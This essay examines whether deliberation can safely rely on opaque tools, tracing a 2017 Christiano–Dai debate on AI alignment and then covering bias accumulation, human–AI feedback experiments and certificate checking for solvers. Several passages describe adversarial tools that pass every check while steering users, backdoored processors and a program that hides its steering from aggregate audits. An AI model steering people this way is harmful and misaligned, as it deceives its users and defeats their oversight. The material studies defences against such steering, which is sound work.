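# Whether an agent that trusts its own deliberation can safely rely on opaque tools

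## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Deliberation is how an agent gets from a question to a conclusion, by thinking, learning and arguing. The agent may be a person, a committee or a machine, and few deliberate without help. A physicist checking whether a theory holds up will use a calculator, software and textbooks, and will have inspected the workings of almost none of them. Such tools are opaque, meaning that their complexity or design makes it hard for the user to establish the properties that affect their safety.

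People trust their own future reasoning, at least enough to leave hard questions to it. They also know that this reasoning will rely on opaque tools. If their trust is reasonable, something must also make it reasonable to rely on the tools, but it is not obvious what. A proof that the tools have the right properties would be enough, but people seldom have one. Evidence that they would have reached much the same conclusions without the tools might also be enough. Or perhaps all that matters is that nobody is using the tools to steer them.

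### The 2017 exchange

The question in this form goes back to a comment thread. On 16 July 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher on AI alignment (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to do what is good for people), published *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's* [sic] *research agenda*. Paul Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory that year and went on to alignment research at OpenAI (Filan 2021). Taylor had doubts about ALBA, Christiano's scheme for making a trustworthy AI out of machine learning alone. The scheme rested on arguments that its parts could plausibly work, and Taylor thought it was hard to analyze formally, largely because the analysis would need a model of how humans reason over time. Taylor wrote that such reasoning is deliberation rather than learning, and that nobody had a suitable model of it.

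Christiano partly agreed. He replied that confidence in any alignment scheme would require a better understanding of deliberation than anyone had. He wanted to find out exactly what one needs to know, and did not think a complete account of good reasoning was necessary. A critic took up this point, which led to the argument about toasters.

The critic was almost certainly Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes as known for work in cryptography and cryptocurrency systems and for long-standing contributions to AI safety. The critical comments use Dai's vocabulary. Dai also complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, much as the critic does in the thread, that people who had looked into Christiano's approach had not written down their criticisms. Dai and Christiano often debated each other, and *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and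 Wei Dai* (Rice, 2018) collects their debates on subjects from decision theory to metaethics.

Dai saw two ways to become confident in a process of deliberation. The first, white-box confidence, requires a formal definition of ideal reasoning, a clear account of why that definition is the right one, and an argument that the algorithm actually running approximates it well. Someone who can prove that the steps of long division always yield the quotient has this kind of confidence in long division, but nobody has it in moral philosophy.

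Black-box confidence doesn't require a definition of good reasoning. Its standard comes from imagining a group of people who deliberate on a question in an ideally safe and supportive environment. They might reach different conclusions on different occasions, so the standard is an outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each conclusion they might reach. A practical process earns confidence if its own outcome distribution is acceptably similar to theirs. A hospital does something like this when it compares a quick diagnostic routine with the verdicts of a panel of unhurried specialists, without any theory of how the specialists think.

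Both labels had an earlier and slightly different use. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* lists what the builder of a benevolent AI could do about the unsolved problems of philosophy. The builder could solve them all beforehand and code in the solutions. In a "black-box" design, the AI would consult the minds of human philosophers, and its builders would still not know what doing philosophy consists in. In a "white-box" design, the builders would have to find that out and program it. The labels there described kinds of AI, whereas in the 2017 thread Dai used them for the grounds a person might have for believing that a machine, or any other deliberator, reasons well.

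Christiano's proposals seemed to Dai to need the black-box kind of confidence, and Dai did not see where it would come from. The proposal under discussion was meta-execution, which answers hard questions by combining many short pieces of real or imitated human work. Dai thought any given process was unlikely to come close enough to the ideal distribution unless it was something like a team of highly accurate uploads (computer copies of particular human minds). Experiments would not settle whether a process was close enough, because nobody can observe where ideal deliberation ends up on philosophical questions, and because a process that agrees with it on the cases tested may still differ on unusual ones. Dai also argued against expecting ideal deliberators to begin by adopting fixed rules of procedure that a machine could follow. Such a group would spend a long time exploring how to deliberate,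 and it would probably keep ways of dropping whatever rules it adopted.

Christiano wanted neither kind of confidence. He answered that an aligned AI need not share the preferences people would have after long reflection, but it has to be competent and help people stay in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they like. He hoped to show only that deliberation can become smarter without taking in "bad" optimisation, which means roughly a component that pushes the conclusions towards an end the deliberator never chose. He put "incorrigible?" in brackets after "bad". *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* describes corrigibility roughly as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control, though a note at the top of the post says that Christiano uses the term somewhat differently.

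This is a weaker aim than Dai's, because a deliberator who learns faster or reads different books could satisfy it and still reach conclusions that the ideal group would rarely reach. Dai suspected that it was also too vague to establish. He asked how Christiano would formalise its two halves, competence and the absence of bad optimisation, and whether an AI that could not work out its user's considered values was to that extent incompetent. Christiano replied that competence can be tested. He admitted that the absence of bad optimisation is hard to formalise, but thought it looked easier than the correctness of a whole process of reasoning, and that it might be one part of that larger problem. His best guess was that good reasoners need a "cognitive immune system". He returned to the matter in 2019 and 2021.

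Dai then supposed that the process contains an opaque component, a machine-learned imitation of human behaviour. Nobody can explain in philosophical, mathematical or algorithmic terms why that component reasons well, so the white-box approach fails. A white-box argument that the process contains no bad optimisation would seem to fail for the same reason. Dai thought the only remaining option was to compare outcomes.

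### A toaster, a SAT solver and a relativity textbook

Christiano replied by supposing that he reasons correctly and also uses a toaster designed by an ordinary engineer, who is less capable than he is at everything. He watched the engineer design and build it to make sure there was no trickery, and he has confirmed that it toasts, but he has no philosophical or mathematical understanding of how the engineer came up with the design. On Dai's view, he said, the only rational ground for using the toaster would be that it leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. It probably does not, since it changes what he eats and so very slightly shifts the relative strength of his various drives. He then raised the same problem for a SAT solver and a relativity textbook made by the same engineer, and asked whether he must be sure that nothing like them ever enters his deliberation before he can have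 confidence in it. He objected that Dai's argument so far had not used any property of the opaque object, so if it worked, it would work against every object.

A SAT solver is a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a logical formula, or reports that none exist. Take three statements, x, y and z, each of which may be true or false, and require all of the following to hold at once:

(x or y), (not x or z), (not y or not z)

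If x is true, the first clause holds, the middle clause forces z to be true, and the last clause then forces y to be false. If x is false, the middle clause holds, the first clause forces y to be true, and the last clause then forces z to be false. So exactly two of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula, one with only x and z true and one with only y true. Anybody can work this out on paper for three variables, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A solver may find a satisfying assignment through a search that no human could follow, but checking that assignment takes only one pass through the clauses.

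Dai at first assumed that the reasoner in Christiano's story was an AI that already reasons correctly. Such an AI would use its current reasoning to decide whether to take in a new object. It would look for proofs, arguments or evidence that it would still reason correctly afterwards, or that the distribution of outcomes would not change too much. Dai then defended each tool separately. An AI that reasons correctly does not let breakfast affect its conclusions, so it should be easy to show that the toaster has no influence. The AI can verify the solver's answers, which makes the solver safe for certain purposes. It may also be able to verify directly that the textbook contains nothing that could manipulate or bias its conclusions.

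When asked what he meant by "opaque", Dai explained that an opaque object is a complex one that nobody designed to be easy to reason about, so it is very hard to find out whether it has the properties needed to use it safely. A typical microprocessor is opaque because it may have flaws and backdoors that are hard to detect, whereas one designed to be provably correct would be transparent. On this definition, opacity depends on the property in question and on who is asking. It is easy to tell whether Christiano's toaster makes toast, but hard to tell how eating that toast for thirty years would affect a person's judgement. Similarly, a solver's search can be opaque even when its answer is easy to check.

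None of the defences satisfied Christiano. He asked Dai to forget the ideal reasoner and suppose that Christiano himself was using the tools. He was happy to trust his future self's reasoning, meaning in particular that finding a way to avoid trusting it was not among his top altruistic priorities. This was so even though his future self would cheerfully use an opaque toaster or textbook under the conditions he had described. Christiano was reporting an attitude, but almost everyone shares it, so it needs explaining, even if a sceptic could say it is mistaken.

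He disputed the claim that the toaster has no influence, pointing out that new memories will by default change the output of deliberation. His objection about the solver was a single sentence: "Satisfying instances produced by an arbitrarily powerful adversary don't seem safe for anything." The three-clause formula illustrates his concern. Both of its satisfying assignments pass every check, so a source with its own goal could supply whichever one served that goal without the checks revealing it. Dai asked whether one could at least use such a solver to break encryption, where usually only one key fits.

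Christiano's strongest objection was about the textbook. He could not see how a check for manipulation or bias would fit into Dai's framework unless Dai expanded it enough to include the kind of argument Christiano was himself hinting at, with "bad" now meaning "manipulating or biasing its outputs". This seems right. Dai had doubted that an argument could rely on "bad optimisation" without a formal definition, but then defended the textbook with a notion of manipulation that had no formal definition either. Anyone who can recognise manipulation in a book without first having a theory of good reasoning has what Christiano was asking for. But his objection does not supply that ability. Both of them still needed a way to recognise manipulation, and neither offered one.

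Dai then stopped defending the tools one by one and said that people who lack a good understanding of correct reasoning can argue only in the black-box manner. They use toasters and textbooks because they have fairly strong evidence that any effect on the outcome distribution is very small and lost in the general noise of human thinking. Dai thought similar evidence would be harder to get for meta-execution, because it imitates what people do over short periods and discards the changes inside their heads, which may matter a great deal in the long run. Dai also warned that the relativity textbook might contain subtle mistakes that lead its reader to reason badly about certain questions. Nobody can exploit such mistakes at present, but in a world with superintelligent AIs, people would need much stronger assurances than those they now rely on.

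### Three kinds of tool

Christiano and Dai were sometimes talking about different tools. The toaster example assumed a less capable engineer, a watchful buyer and a working test. These conditions make it unlikely that somebody built the toaster to do something else, but they have little to do with whether anyone understands toasters. Dai's microprocessor, which may have a backdoor, comes with no such conditions, and in Christiano's remark about the solver, the source is openly hostile. Grounds for trust that are adequate for the toaster may be worthless for the hostile solver, so it helps to treat these three cases separately.

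An honest but faulty tool makes mistakes that favour no particular conclusion, so its errors average out over many uses. If a thermometer reads half a degree too high or too low at random, the average of a thousand readings will be very close to the true temperature. A solver of this kind might occasionally answer the formula above with "all three true", but anyone who checks will see that this breaks the last clause.

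A slightly biased tool repeatedly errs in the same direction, even if nobody intended it to. A thermometer that always reads a tenth of a degree high can be more accurate in a single reading than a noisy one, but taking a thousand readings does not correct its error. A solver can be biased without ever giving a wrong answer. Suppose a solver always tries "true" for x before "false" because that was convenient for its programmer. It will always return the solution in which x and z are true, and never the one in which only y is true. If x stands for "build the cheaper bridge" and an engineering office uses the solver for ten thousand bridges, every answer will pass its check, but the office will end up with many more cheap bridges than if the solver had chosen at random which value to try first.

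An adversary is a source that chooses its outputs to move the agent towards the source's own goal. Its choice depends on what will happen to the answer afterwards, whereas bias does not. An adversary could give the office the assignment the office would have picked anyway on 9,999 occasions and a different one for the single bridge that matters to the adversary, and its average over all ten thousand would still look excellent.

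The textbook in Dai's warning does not fit neatly into any of these. Its author was honest, and its mistakes may not lean in any particular direction. For most readers it is a good book with some errors. But if someone else knows where the errors are and can choose which questions the reader takes up next, the reader faces an adversary even though no one has altered the book.

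## What would count as a tool changing the outcome of deliberation?

A person who thinks about the same hard question in two different months may reach different answers, perhaps because of a chance conversation or a book that happened to be at hand. Because there is no single conclusion the person would have reached without a tool, deliberation is better modelled as a random process that leads from a question to a distribution of outcomes. On the simplest account, a tool changes the outcome of deliberation if that distribution is different with the tool than without it.

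### Measuring the change

A common measure of such a difference is the total variation distance. For each conclusion c, take the probability P₁(c) of reaching it with the tool and the probability P₀(c) of reaching it without. Ignore the sign of the difference, add up the differences for all conclusions, and halve the sum:

d = ½ Σ |P₁(c) − P₀(c)|

Halving the sum prevents double counting, since any probability one conclusion gains must come from the others. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no conclusion in common. If a tool turns a 50/50 split between two conclusions into 52/48, the distance is ½ (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02.

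Nobody could notice a change of this size in themselves. Even an observer who knew both distributions would be right at most 51% of the time when guessing from one person's conclusion whether that person had used the tool. But among 10,000 independent deliberators, the tool raises the expected number reaching the first conclusion from 5,000 to 5,200. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the increase is four standard deviations. That assumes we know the baseline is exactly 50/50. If we had to estimate it from another 10,000 people who didn't use the tool, the gap would be about 2.8 standard deviations, which is still hard to attribute to chance.

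The distance measures how much the distribution changes, so it can miss changes in individuals. If a tool reversed everyone's answer in a population split evenly between yes and no, the population would still be evenly split, and the distance would be zero even though everyone had changed their mind. So in the thread under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Christiano could be right that new memories change what a person concludes, and Dai could also be right that a toaster barely changes the distribution.

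The distance also doesn't reflect the stakes. A shift of 0.02 from one decent restaurant to another counts the same as a shift of 0.02 towards a ruinous war. The distance does limit the expected loss, however. If the worst conclusion is worse than the best by an amount L, a tool at distance d can lower the expected result by at most d × L. At a distance of 0.02, the limit is 2% of L, which is small for a choice of restaurant but can still be large for a decision that could lead to war.

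### Does noise drown a small bias?

Dai defended everyday tools on the grounds that their effects get lost in the noise of human thinking. That is plausible for a single use, but people use their tools repeatedly.

Suppose that each step of deliberation shifts a person's leaning on some question at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The person also uses a tool at every step, and each use adds a bias of 0.05 in the same direction. The random shifts partly cancel out, so after n steps their total has a standard deviation of √n, while the total bias is 0.05n. The two are equal after 400 steps. After that, the bias is larger, and the gap keeps growing.

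Now suppose the person also rechecks old steps and listens to objections, so that each step keeps only 90% of the earlier deviation. The bias stops growing when the 10% lost at each step equals the 0.05 added, which happens at 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The variance v of the noise settles where v = 0.81v + 1, so its standard deviation is about 2.3. If the person answers yes whenever the leaning is above zero, the chances of a yes are as follows (without the tool, they would always be 50%).

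| | Bias | Noise | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 use | 0.05 | 1 | 52% |
| After 400 uses, no correction | 20 | 20 | 84% |
| After 1,600 uses, no correction | 80 | 40 | 98% |
| After any large number of uses, 90% kept | 0.5 | 2.3 | 59% |

In the long run, whether deliberation corrects itself matters more than how large a single error is. Making the tool ten times less biased only postpones the crossing point from 400 uses to 40,000, whereas a correction of just over half a percent per step keeps the original bias below the noise indefinitely. Correction isn't always enough, though. With a bias of 0.5 per use, even the process that keeps 90% would settle at a bias of 5, more than twice its noise. And 59% is still a distance of 0.09 from the baseline, which no individual would notice but which would affect a large population.

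Dai did mention correction, but only in brackets, where he wrote that a textbook by another human is unlikely to derail deliberation in a way it can't eventually recover from. This remark supports his conclusion better than the appeal to noise does.

Deliberation may also be path-dependent, meaning that early steps influence later ones. A standard toy model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The colours might stand for considerations on two sides of a question, where accepting one consideration makes it easier to accept others like it. The share of red balls eventually settles, with equal probability, anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding one extra red ball before the first draw raises the chance that red ends up in the majority from 1/2 to 3/4. Adding one to an urn that already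 holds a thousand balls changes the expected final share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a process like this, a tool that people meet early, such as a first textbook, can affect the outcome far more than a worse tool that they meet late.

### The order in which philosophers meet their examples

Which of these models human deliberation resembles is an empirical question. The available experiments give only a partial answer because they last minutes rather than years. Some of the best-known ones vary the order in which people consider examples.

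Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked professional philosophers and two comparison groups to judge hypothetical moral cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing somebody into its path. People who see Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch almost as harshly, while people who see Switch first are more likely to accept it and condemn only Push. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* that 54% of the philosophers rated the two cases equally in one order and 73% in the other. Among those with doctorates who worked on ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

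In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect did not shrink. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch equally if Switch came first and 45% if it came second. That is a distance of 0.21, about ten times the shift from 50/50 to 52/48, produced without any false statement or new argument. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very cases, or a stable opinion about them, were no less affected. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still suspect that some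 level of expertise gives protection but have found no evidence of it.

Wording had an even larger effect. The same participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among the philosophers, 79% took the risk when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. When participants then met a similar problem with the opposite wording, their answers moved closer to an even split. They may have been correcting themselves slightly, or they may have wanted to be consistent.

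Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that further studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers and found new effects of this kind.

The order of examples matters most in the long run if it also affects the principles people adopt, because they apply those principles to new cases. The 2012 study suggested that it does. At the end, the experimenters asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. After one order, 62% of the philosophers endorsed it, compared with 46% after the other. If order does have this effect, an accident at the start can influence later judgments, as early draws do in Pólya's urn. But the follow-up did not reproduce the result. Its figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Only 66 philosophers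 took the follow-up under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. So there is good evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases, but only weak evidence that it changes people's principles.

### Learning a machine's bias

In those experiments the influence came from outside and stayed the same. A tool that learns from its users can pass their own errors back to them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these judgements then classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

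To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with the same slight lean towards "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network learned a bias of 3 percentage points, the same as in the labels. When they were otherwise random, it learned to classify every group as more sad. If the labels contain no other information, always answering "more sad" matches 53% of them, and no other strategy does better. The argument from noise assumes that noise hides a small bias, but here it left the bias as the only pattern to learn.

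Fifty new participants then worked with the network that had learned from human judgements. They first judged on their own and soon corrected a slight initial lean towards "more sad". Then, on each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched in about a third of the cases. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also drifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. A group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift. People also learned less of the network's bias when the experimenters told them that its answers came from a human.

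In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested the effects of bias and noise separately. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from three simple algorithms. One was accurate, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors of the same average size. The noisy algorithm left people no more biased than before. The biased one raised their own estimates by about two points, and the accurate one made their estimates more accurate. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

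The researchers also used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people, one from each of six groups by race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing such pictures. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after, and every other group's share fell slightly, which gives a total variation distance of 0.058. For a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the distance was 0.030, which was not statistically significant. Two samples of human judgements almost never match exactly, so without a control group, a distance above zero is little evidence that a tool changed people's choices.

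Other laboratories have found similar effects. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues had 782 people describe strangers' characters from photographs, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Advice that followed gender stereotypes strengthened the participants' own stereotyping. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes cancelled and even reversed this bias, but participants took up such advice less readily. A second experiment with new participants confirmed the main results. If this asymmetry is general, a tool that shares its users' bias will spread it more easily than another tool can remove it.

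Glickman and Sharot left open how long the acquired bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, offer a partial answer. Their participants had the easy task of sorting pictures of tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 60% dark cells. On these samples, people with the AI's advice made errors 35% of the time, against 4% for people who worked alone. After the experimenters switched the AI off, the rates were 24% and 6%, so the excess fell from 31 percentage points to 18. Among people who had read a warning that AI systems can be biased, the error rate after the switch-off was 15%, which was not reliably different from that of people who had worked alone.

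So people do correct themselves, but more than half of the excess remained when the experiment ended, on a task they could do almost perfectly without help. The test after the switch-off had only 25 trials, and nobody checked whether the rest of the bias faded over the following days. People deliberating about ethics might correct themselves better, because they have more time for objections, or worse, because they can't check their answer by counting dark cells.

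### Compared with what?

To tell how far a tool has changed the outcome of deliberation, we need another outcome to compare it with. In the experiments with faces and tissue samples there was a right answer, and the experimenters could also observe people who worked alone. Moral questions usually have no agreed answer, and what people conclude alone in an afternoon is a poor standard. Dai's standard was what a group would conclude if it deliberated in ideal conditions. Some philosophers go further and hold that such reflection determines what is right for a person to value. On this view, often called idealising subjectivism, something is valuable for you if a better-informed and more clear-headed version of you would value it.

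Either way, someone has to specify the ideal conditions. One version of Anna might spend ten years working in a hospice, while another spends them studying the history of economic growth. Both learn only true things and reason carefully. The first ends up caring most about relieving suffering, the second about long-run progress, and each thinks the other has missed something. If there is an independent truth about what matters, one of them may be closer to it. But if what matters for Anna is whatever she would conclude after reflection, there is no further standard for choosing between them. The present Anna could choose between the two paths, but she may have no firm opinion about them. An idealised Anna could choose for her, but someone would first have to decide which idealised Anna to consult.

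If reflection has no single endpoint, the baseline is a family of distributions. Suppose that 30% of deliberators reach some conclusion under one acceptable procedure and 70% under another. Accepting any tool that keeps the figure within this range would give whoever chooses the tool a great deal of power over the result, because a tool that always produced 30% and a tool that always produced 70% would both pass.

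Averaging over the alternatives sometimes solves the problem. No one has a good reason to consider either Switch or Push first, so choosing the order by coin toss is a fair baseline. In the follow-up study, that baseline would lead about 34.5% of people to rate the two cases equally, and a program that always showed Switch first would differ from it by about 10 percentage points. For Anna's decades, however, there is no agreed list of alternatives to average over.

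### Three criteria

Even with a baseline, a safe tool may not have to leave the distribution unchanged. A calculator changes what people conclude by preventing mistakes, and that is why they use it. Two other criteria allow for this. Under the first, a change is acceptable if the agent would endorse it. Under the second, it is acceptable as long as nobody is steering the agent towards somebody else's goal. The second is close to Christiano's hope of avoiding "bad" optimisation.

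The three come apart in a simple case. Ethics committees at many hospitals must decide whether scarce organs should go first to the sickest patients or to those who would gain the most years of life. Without any aids, half of the committees choose each policy. Now consider three tools:

- A statistics program corrects a common mistake in estimates of survival, and 70% of the committees come to favour years of life.
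- A search engine lists articles alphabetically by author. By coincidence the most persuasive articles for treating the sickest first are at the top, and 60% of the committees come to favour that policy.
- A manufacturer of medical equipment supplies a program that nudges large hospitals towards the policy that sells more of its machines. To avoid attention, the program nudges small hospitals the other way, so the overall split remains 50/50.

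| Tool | Same distribution? | Change endorsed? | No steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabetical search engine | No | No | Yes |
| Manufacturer's program | Yes, overall | No | No |

The first criterion gets two of these wrong, since it rejects the useful program and passes the dishonest one. Comparing large and small hospitals separately would expose the manufacturer, but only if somebody thought to do it, and the manufacturer can choose a split that nobody is likely to examine.

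Endorsement gives the intuitively right answer each time, provided that the committees know how each tool works. But if they are asked before they use a tool, they can't know where it will lead, and if they are asked afterwards, it may have influenced the judgement they use to assess it. The experiments suggest that this influence is a real danger. In Vicente and Matute's study, participants who followed the AI's wrong advice most often also tended to find its advice more useful and to trust medical AI more. It is safer to describe the mechanism in advance and ask whether the committee would want its conclusions to depend on it, since few committees would agree to a mechanism that let alphabetical order influence who gets an organ.

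The ban on steering needs no baseline and leaves people free to learn. It does require a way to tell steering from honest argument, which is hard. It also permits the search engine, because nobody intended its effect. That effect may do little harm if the committees revisit their policies and hear from critics who found their reading elsewhere. But if they use the same search engine for every revision and build each policy on the last, alphabetical order could determine the outcome as firmly as the manufacturer would have.

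## When is it enough to check the tool's answer?

Dai defended the SAT solver on the grounds that its user can verify its answers. When verification works, it avoids the problems with baselines and endorsement, because the user only has to judge whether each answer is correct, without needing an opinion about the tool. Whether it works depends on what the tool outputs for the user to check.

### Checking that no solution exists

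A satisfying assignment needs only one pass through the clauses, and even a hostile solver can't get an incorrect one past that check. But if the solver reports that no satisfying assignment exists, there is no assignment to check. Take these four clauses:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

Anyone can check a two-variable problem by trying all four assignments and seeing that each breaks a clause. A problem with thousands of variables has too many assignments to try, so the user needs a proof. The classic method is resolution, which combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. The clauses (x or y) and (x or not y) together imply x, because y can make only one of them true and x must make the other true. Similarly, (not x or y) and (not x or not y) imply not x. Combining x with not x leaves the empty clause, which cannot be true.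 Each step follows from earlier clauses, so the four original clauses cannot all be true.

Such a derivation is called a refutation, and it is one kind of certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer without trusting its source. Even an adversary cannot write a refutation that passes the check if the formula has a solution. Valid steps never lead from such a formula to the empty clause, so a forged refutation must contain an invalid step, and the checker examines every step the conclusion depends on. The adversary can still refuse to supply a refutation, but the user will then know that the answer is unconfirmed.

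### How solvers write their proofs

Modern solvers write proofs in larger steps than single resolutions. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates the LRAT format with the four clauses above, numbered 1 to 4. The whole refutation takes two lines:

- Line 5 adds the clause x and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true.
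- Line 6 adds the empty clause and cites 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails.

An older format, DRAT, leaves out the citations, so the checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction. An LRAT checker doesn't have to search, so it can be a much simpler program. Both formats let a solver delete clauses it no longer needs. They also let it add some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable.

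The best-known proof of this kind concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a whole triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Their formula has one variable per number, which records the number's group, and two clauses per triple, which forbid putting all three numbers in the same group. They could also assume that 2,520 is in the first group. This assumption does not follow from the formula, but the groups are interchangeable, so if any solution exists, there is also one with 2,520 in the first group.

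A computer can check the division for 7,824 in a second. The proof for 7,825 took two days on 800 processor cores and filled almost 200 terabytes, although Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run in which solving the problem took 508 processor days and checking the result with a formally verified checker took 2,608. So checking a certificate can take longer than finding the answer, but the user then has to trust only the checker, which is slower and simpler than the solver.

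A formally verified checker comes with its own machine-checked proof that it never accepts a refutation of a solvable formula. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the LRAT proof format and presented two such checkers, one of them almost as fast as the standard unverified program. Solvers can now produce LRAT directly. In *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves that every set of 30 points with no three on a line contains an empty hexagon, the solver CaDiCaL sent its proof to a verified checker as it ran, so nobody had to store the proof. Philipp's verified checker, written by AI agents, is as fast on one thread as the fastest unverified checker, and on eight threads it takes 38% of that time. He tested it on proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

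Better engineering cannot always make a certificate short enough to check. Some simple formulas, such as one stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole, have only exponentially long refutations by resolution. Stronger proof formats allow a short refutation of this one, but most computer scientists expect that in any format some formulas will have no short refutation, though nobody has proved it.

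### Errors in solvers and checkers

Solvers do give wrong answers. Z3, a widely used solver that handles arithmetic and sets as well as plain logic, has had dozens of recorded bugs that affect correctness. Philipp found further defects in five solvers and three proof checkers and reported most of them to the developers in November 2026. In one case, Z3 had to find a set B of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but Z3 reported that no such set exists. Another solver, clasp, reported the wrong option as optimal.

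The defective checkers were unverified programs. One of them, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it took −010 to mean −8 and accepted a false refutation of a formula that has a solution. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all of these bad certificates.

The new solver Sundance had a different fault. It ignored the commands that introduce and withdraw temporary assumptions, so it sometimes solved a different problem from the one in its input. It then wrote a valid proof about the wrong problem, which a verified checker correctly accepted. The remedy is for the checker to read the original problem instead of the solver's version of it.

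### Certificates outside logic

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) argues that programs in general should return each answer with a certificate that lets the user check it. Suppose a program has to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together. If it succeeds, the seating plan is the certificate. If it reports that no plan exists, it can return a list of an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next and the last is an enemy of the first. Guests along the list would have to alternate between the tables, which would put the first and last at the same table.

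A user can check a greatest common divisor in a similar way. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The user confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the 3 and the −1.

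Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, showed that a user can sometimes do without a certificate by asking the program more questions. Suppose a program reports that two networks of anonymous people, G and H, differ in structure, meaning that their members can't be matched up so that all the friendships correspond. The user secretly tosses a coin, shuffles the members of G if it lands heads or of H if it lands tails, and asks whether the shuffled network has the same structure as G. If G and H really differ, a correct program will answer yes after every head and no after every tail. If they have the same structure, the shuffled network doesn't reveal how the coin landed, so the program can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

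Rūsiņš Freivalds described an even simpler random test in 1977, for matrix multiplication. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a tool returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. To check C, the user picks a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 at random and compares A(Br) with Cr, which avoids multiplying A by B again. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the user detects the error. The vector (1, 1) also reveals it, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) do not. One round therefore catches this error with probability 1/2.

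The test catches any other error with probability at least 1/2. Let D = AB − C have a nonzero entry d in row i and column j, and let r be the test's random vector of 0s and 1s. Entry i of Dr is d × rⱼ plus a sum s that does not depend on rⱼ. If s is zero, rⱼ = 1 exposes the error; otherwise, rⱼ = 0 does. Since the two values are equally likely, a wrong product survives k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method of computing the product.

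The probability comes from the user's own coin tosses, so the guarantee holds whether the tool is noisy, biased or hostile. But the user must choose r after receiving C, because an adversary who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any error in the second column without being caught.

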